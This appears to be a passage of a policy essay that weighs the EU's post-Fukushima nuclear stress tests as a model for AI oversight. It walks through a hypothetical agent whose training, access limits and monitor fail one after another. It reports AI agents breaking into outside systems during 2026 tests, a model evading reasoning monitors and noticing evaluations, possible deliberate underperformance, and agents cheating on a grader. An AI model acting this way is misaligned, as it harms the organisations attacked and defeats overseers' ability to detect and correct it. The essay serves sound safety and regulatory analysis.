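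The draft of March 2026 would have given evaluators far more access than the nuclear peer reviewers had. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and to everything the developer's own employees can see. The draft would also have let the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators were testing. Uuk points to a warning by METR, an evaluation organisation, that it could not rule out that OpenAI's o3 model was deliberately underperforming in METR's 2025 tests.

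Uuk also wanted evaluators to test each model with and without its safety measures. The main purpose would be to find out what the model is capable of, but this comes close to the nuclear method because it removes one defence and examines what remains. Unlike the nuclear method, it doesn't then remove the next defence.

The Commission may evaluate a model but does not have to evaluate all of them, whereas the nuclear tests covered every plant. In the United States and Britain, governments test some models by agreement with the companies. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* announced such agreements with the American centre and with Britain's AI Security Institute. American oversight may be tougher in practice than these agreements suggest. ARI says that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of frontier models "based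 on unspecified criteria". If so, models that fail can be blocked in the United States even though there is no published test.

The gap between the nuclear stress tests and current AI oversight is widest in **peer review**. According to LatticeFlow AI, the EU has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts who advise the Commission's AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to assess them. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) describes the panel as one of three bodies that support the Commission and the member states in enforcing the law. The panel therefore helps regulators do their work, whereas the nuclear peer reviewers in 2012 examined work that a regulator had already finished.

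An international version would need government bodies that can review each other. ControlAI, which campaigns for stricter regulation, notes that governments committed at a 2024 summit to building AI safety institutes. The institutes have since formed an international network and run some tests together. But no country seems to have opened its AI evaluations to the kind of review in which, say, British experts read an American evaluation of a model, send in written questions and then visit the developer.

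Private auditors could do some of this work if they were independent enough. Credit rating agencies were not independent enough before the financial crisis, because they took fees from the firms whose securities they rated and sometimes advised on how to design them. Auditors whom AI developers choose and pay would have a similar conflict of interest.

The draft EU rules looked at an expert's ties to AI companies over the previous 12 months. Uuk compares this with three years at the European Medicines Agency and five at the European Food Safety Authority. The proposal from Uuk would bar anyone with current ties to a developer and stop evaluators from joining one for a year afterwards. But it is lenient about past jobs until August 2028, because few qualified people work outside the industry. ControlAI prefers a public solution, in which the safety institutes become independent regulators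 with enforcement powers.

**Published follow-up.** The draft EU rules had no provision for publishing evaluation results, and Uuk asked for public summaries with trade secrets removed. AI oversight also has no counterpart to the nuclear action plans. An AI version would be a public list of what each developer has to fix and by when.

### A hypothetical case: an agent whose safeguards fail

A hypothetical developer runs an AI agent on its own computers to write and test software. The same network holds confidential customer records. The developer has trained the agent to stick to its task, and the agent's account has no access to the records. A second model monitors the agent and alerts staff to anything suspicious. Staff also read the activity logs once a day and need 30 minutes to cut the agent off after they notice a problem.

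A nuclear-style specification would require the developer to assume that these safeguards fail one after another, however unlikely that is. At each step, the developer would have to state what harm becomes possible, how soon anyone would notice, and what could still stop it.

First, the training fails and the agent starts doing things outside its task. It can damage the software it is working on but can't reach the customer records. The monitor alerts staff within five minutes, who cut the agent off and restore the software from a backup.

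Next, the limits on the agent's account fail as well. The agent can now reach the records, and it would take an hour to copy them all to an outside computer. Staff get the alert after five minutes and need another 30 to act, so they stop the copying 25 minutes before it would finish, but some records have already been copied.

Finally, the monitor fails too. Nobody gets an alert, and the next reading of the logs could be 24 hours away, but the agent still needs only an hour. This failure is the cliff edge, because the developer now loses all of the records instead of some, and a customer may be the first to notice.

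Suppose the developer then discovers that the account limits and the monitor both rely on the same login system. A single fault in that system would disable both, just as one flood reached both the transformers and the diesel generators at the riverside plant. The second step would never happen separately, so the developer would not have the 25 minutes to spare.

The developer can now compare remedies. Even if staff read the logs every two hours, they could still act an hour too late. Giving the monitor its own login system would stop one fault from disabling both safeguards. A separate device that limits how fast data can leave the network might help even more. If it stretched the copying to 48 hours, staff who noticed after a full day could still cut the agent off 23 and a half hours before the copying finished. The developer would also have to say where its figures came from, and a regulator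 should trust figures from a timed drill more than guesses.

The figure that most needs checking is how long it would take anyone to notice. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, disclosed that an AI agent had compromised its infrastructure. The agent was OpenAI's, and Fortune (2026) reported that it had been outside its test area for a week before OpenAI realised. If the hypothetical developer took that long, even the 48-hour limit would not save the records.

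## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

How well the nuclear stress tests fit AI depends on what someone wants from them. Hatz found the 43 works on nuclear lessons for AI by searching academic databases and the web, then checking reference lists. Hatz included only works that were mainly about AI, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. Hatz calls the group on domestic safety regulation relatively new, and suggests that the EU's AI Act and the national AI safety institutes created the demand for it. Hatz's example search terms, such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", lean towards weapons, so the review may have missed some work on reactor safety.

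Hatz argues that most uses of the analogy between AI and nuclear technology don't require close similarity, in response to critics who often say the two are too different to compare. Nuclear history provides concepts such as deterrence and cautionary examples of failed policies, and it makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. But Hatz concedes that copying a policy directly requires close similarity.

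Cautionary lessons from nuclear power can apply to AI despite the differences between reactors and language models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research which found that Japan's nuclear governance before Fukushima encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. That warning applies to any AI company whose managers can ignore bad news.

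An AI exercise modelled on the nuclear stress tests would have to copy their techniques as well as their name. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make a similar point about safety cases in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Safety cases are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, and AI researchers now justify them by their record in such industries. Feakins and colleagues object that this justification fails if AI researchers leave out the techniques that produced the record. Aerospace engineers call an engine safe because of decisions they made throughout its design, while AI safety cases tend to rest on tests of a finished model that found nothing wrong. An AI "stress test" would have the same flaw if it never assumed that a safeguard had failed.

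Each part of the nuclear stress tests relied on particular facts about reactors, hazards or regulators. Whether a part is a useful model for testing AI depends much more on whether similar facts hold for AI than on how closely AI resembles nuclear power overall.

### AI has no agreed scale of severity

Nuclear engineers can measure a flood in metres and calculate how long fuel takes to overheat, but AI has no agreed design basis and no unit for measuring how far an event exceeds one. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, point out that bank capital works as a buffer because it is measured in the same unit as the loss, and because later income can replace lost money. They find no equivalent for the harm an AI agent might do.

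Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that anyone who legally runs a nuclear plant must understand its mechanisms so deeply, and have so many backups, that the plant can often recover from even several unprecedented failures. Their paper is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of catastrophe from superintelligent AI, though they speak only for themselves.

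Collman and colleagues think AI developers have no such understanding. The five company safety frameworks they reviewed, all from early 2025 or before, mostly list dangers the company can foresee and then test for them. None estimates the risk from unforeseen dangers. They add that a capability test sets only a lower bound on what a model can do, because someone else may get more out of it than the testers did. An engineer can calculate what a river at 6.1 metres does to a diesel generator, but a developer has no comparable way to calculate what an agent will do if it has ten times as long to work.

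This objection to measuring safety margins for AI is serious, but the nuclear tests relied less on deep understanding than it suggests. The part that went best covered the loss of power and cooling, and it mainly required engineers to assume a failure and count the hours left. An AI developer can similarly compare how long an agent needs to do harm with how long staff need to notice and stop it.

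Reverse stress testing is another partial solution to the missing scale. Testers start from the failure and work backwards to the conditions that would cause it, rather than picking a scenario first. Nagaraj and Lee say this matters when analysts can't list the dangerous scenarios in advance, and they consider this the usual situation with AI agents.

The hypothetical developer described earlier could start from the loss of every customer record. The agent would need access to the records, a route out of the network, and an hour in which nobody stops it. Without rating the severity of anything, the developer can then look for events that would create all three conditions together, and should soon find the login system that the account limits and the monitor share.

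*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) describes an algorithm that automates a related search, exploring a simulation to find the most likely path to a failure. One variant looks for situations in which one system fails and another does not. A regulator could use something similar to check whether a new model fails where its predecessor did not, which is easier than determining how safe the new model is. But the algorithm needs a realistic simulation and a sensible estimate of how likely different events are, and AI testers may have neither. Working backwards also helps only with final failures that somebody has thought of in advance.

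### A model can notice the test

Unlike a reactor, a frontier AI model might recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave better as a result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model in November 2026, recorded more signs of evaluation awareness than before. In some tests the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Collman and colleagues count this among the basic differences between AI and mature industries, where the system being assessed can't subvert the assessment.

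OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026 during which agents broke into outside systems in search of solutions to their tasks. Most had already got the right answer by cheating, but they had read about the evaluation online and concluded that the grader would also check how they had found it, so many kept attacking. OpenAI's version of the grader made no such check. The agents' behaviour therefore depended partly on a false belief about the test that the testers could hardly have allowed for.

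The nuclear method deals well with some of this. If testers assume that an agent is working against its developer, they don't have to catch it doing so. They can measure things that don't depend on what the agent believes about the test: how long staff take to cut it off, whether two safeguards share a login system, and how fast data can leave the network.

Evaluation awareness matters again when a time estimate depends on the agent's ability, such as when the agent must first find a flaw in the network. A model that holds back during the test might take ten hours to do something it could do in one, and the developer would then overestimate how long staff have to respond. Pessimistic assumptions help, and nuclear operators mostly used them, but nuclear engineers had a much better idea of how pessimistic to be than AI developers do.

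Running a model without its safeguards can also cause the accident that the testers want to study. OpenAI reduced the safeguards in its July evaluations to find out what the models could do. Nuclear regulators avoided this danger in 2011 by keeping the exercise on paper. They had good reason, since the 1986 Chernobyl accident happened during a safety test. An AI stress test would also need to do its most dangerous steps on paper.

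### Models change faster than reviewers can work

Operators modify a nuclear plant over years, so a review that takes a year still describes roughly the same plant. AI models change much faster. METR, an evaluation organisation, measures their progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that time horizons on its largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

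The nuclear stress tests took nearly eleven months, from the start of the operators' assessments to ENSREG's endorsement of the final review. If an AI stress test took as long, the length of tasks that the newest models can handle would double three times at METR's rate, reaching eight times the length that the models in the first self-assessments could handle.

The pace of AI progress may be increasing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR assessed Anthropic and found capabilities improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

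Evaluators also have trouble measuring AI capabilities as they grow. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the longest time horizon would grow from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. Less than two months later, a new model already had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because METR was running out of tasks hard enough to tell strong models apart. Engineers could not design a dyke using flood measurements that uncertain.

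A review of an AI model can go out of date when the next model is released, but a review of the systems around it can stay useful for longer, because a company may keep the same login system, network and staff routines through several generations of models. Developers could also answer a shared set of questions again for each major model, without waiting for a full international review.

They would still need new answers, however. If the hypothetical developer's next model can copy all the records in 30 minutes instead of 60, staff who need 35 minutes will be too late, even though the safeguards have not changed.

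### Few people have both the expertise and the access

The nuclear peer review could find 80 reviewers because many European countries had regulated reactors for decades. Their regulators had experienced staff, files to consult and licensed sites to inspect. Only a few companies in a few countries build frontier AI, and many of the people best able to review it work for those companies.

Access is at least as scarce. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company. But Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The nuclear reviewers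 had an easier problem, because details such as the height of a dyke don't help a rival power company.

Nagaraj and Lee describe a useful standard that bank supervisors have for reviewers. Reviewers need the competence to find flaws, an incentive to look for them, and enough influence to get changes made. If any of these is missing, the review loses its value. METR has the competence, but it has limited influence over a company that can redact its reports. A safety regulator that can demand documents has much more influence.

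The shortage of expertise may be less of an obstacle than it seems. Austria had no operating nuclear plants in 2012, yet it was among the most persistent questioners. A country with no frontier developer could ask how long staff take to shut down an agent, or which safeguards depend on the same system. Answering these questions would also reveal fewer trade secrets than explaining how a company trains its models.

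Some of the works in Hatz's review propose that private auditors check governance and security under public oversight, while public bodies carry out the evaluations most critical to safety. This would make better use of scarce experts, but it wouldn't persuade rival governments to show each other what their most capable models can do.

### A flood does not choose its moment

The nuclear tests centred on natural hazards and left most security questions to a separate group. That division would not work for AI, where misuse and attack are among the main dangers. Criminals may use a model to break into computers, spies may steal it, and an AI agent may itself look for flaws in the systems around it.

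Unlike a flood, an attacker can wait until the diesel generators are out for repair. Nagaraj and Lee model a deliberate attack as one in which the attacker chooses what would be left to chance in a natural disaster. In their model, better detection can push attackers towards irreversible harm, and an AI model that many organisations share is a more tempting target. The idea of a 10,000-year event is meaningful for floods, at least when the records are good, but not for cyberattacks.

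The nuclear method applies better here than its subject matter suggests, because engineers assumed a defence had been lost, whatever the cause or likelihood. An AI specification could require developers to assume the worst timing and combination of failures, since an attacker would look for both.

The nuclear engineers also had to assume that an event hit every reactor on a site at once. Many organisations may use the same AI model, so a single flaw could affect all of them together, and an AI stress test would have to consider every user of the model.

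The scope of the nuclear tests also fits AI badly. The tests stopped at the plant fence and did not cover evacuation, but someone who misuses a released AI model does the damage on other people's computers. An AI test limited to the developer's own systems would miss much of the risk.

The nuclear tests were also very open, which is easier when the hazard is a flood than when it is an attacker who can exploit published weaknesses. Feakins and colleagues note that safety cases and security cases have historically been separate fields. AI regulators can't separate them as cleanly, because a flaw that lets an AI agent escape its containment by accident may also give an attacker access. Regulators could publish which safeguard failed and the developer's deadline for fixing it, but withhold the technical details until it is fixed.

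### Could the 2026 incidents play Fukushima's part?

AI's closest equivalent to Fukushima is a series of incidents that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026. OpenAI called one of them, the break-in at Hugging Face, an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). OpenAI's agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI later wrote that an internal team had seen agents getting forbidden internet access in late May, but that the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July had not understood what was happening.

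Other developers then checked their own records. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which its models had hacked real organisations. The company blamed a configuration error that had given the models internet access, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says AI models accessed systems of 3 real organizations during testing*. Axios adds that Meta reported a similar incident. Checking was the right reaction, and a little like what national regulators ordered in the spring of 2011, except that each company decided for itself what to look for.

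The European Commission's response has been narrower than its response to Fukushima. In October its AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls the requests the first test of the EU's AI rules. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that report, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient.

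Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, although officially it was still assessing the replies. The AI Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, found that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents at all. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess the risks of internal research.

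The nuclear tests covered every plant in the EU, including those where nothing had gone wrong. In 2026 the Commission questioned two companies about their own incidents. Such investigations may establish who broke the rules, but they will not show what would happen if the safeguards failed at a developer that has not yet had an incident.

The July incident has so far not led governments to order a common review, probably largely because it did less harm than Fukushima. The Fukushima accident drove a great many people from their homes, while the July incident exposed credentials and some private data, and OpenAI says it did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot", which seems fair.

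### What survives the differences

Isaak Mengesha argues in *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* that the AI field can't safely wait for a disaster like Fukushima before it learns to coordinate. Other high-risk fields learned over decades, often after a disaster forced them to. Mengesha expects AI incidents to become more severe and to leave less time to respond, so governments and companies would have to prepare beforehand.

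AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, with tests and conditions for release, and neglect how different organisations would work together after prevention fails. Nuclear safety has more to offer here. The stress tests devoted one of their three topics to managing an accident after the core had started to melt, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for classifying incidents, so that nobody has to argue about what the terms mean in a crisis.

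Mengesha proposes a public registry of responses. An independent panel would write the scenarios, such as one in which a model has copied itself to outside computers. Each developer, cloud company, infrastructure operator and government agency would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do, and what resources it had set aside. The authority running the registry would compare the plans and look for gaps. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act as promised.

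The proposal shares the nuclear tests' most transferable idea, which is to assume that protections fail. Testers can make that assumption without a severity scale, the AI model's cooperation or an estimate of how likely an attack is. But Nagaraj and Lee prove, within their formal model, that nothing can replace prevention when a harm is irreversible and no reviewer can catch the action in time. Staff at the hypothetical developer can restore damaged software from a backup, but they can't take back customer records that have already left the company.

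A common specification also carries over to AI, provided it requires developers to report response times and shared weaknesses rather than a single safety margin. Developers would have to respond to it far more often than nuclear operators did. Outside review carries over only if reviewers have a right to see the evidence without the company's permission, which is a harder condition to meet.

Of the stress tests' features, **published follow-up** depends least on anything specific to reactors. An AI regulator can list missing safeguards and their deadlines as easily as a nuclear regulator can list missing pumps, if it withholds details that would help an attacker. It would also face the same temptation to lose interest once the easy fixes were done, and by then developers would have replaced their models several times.
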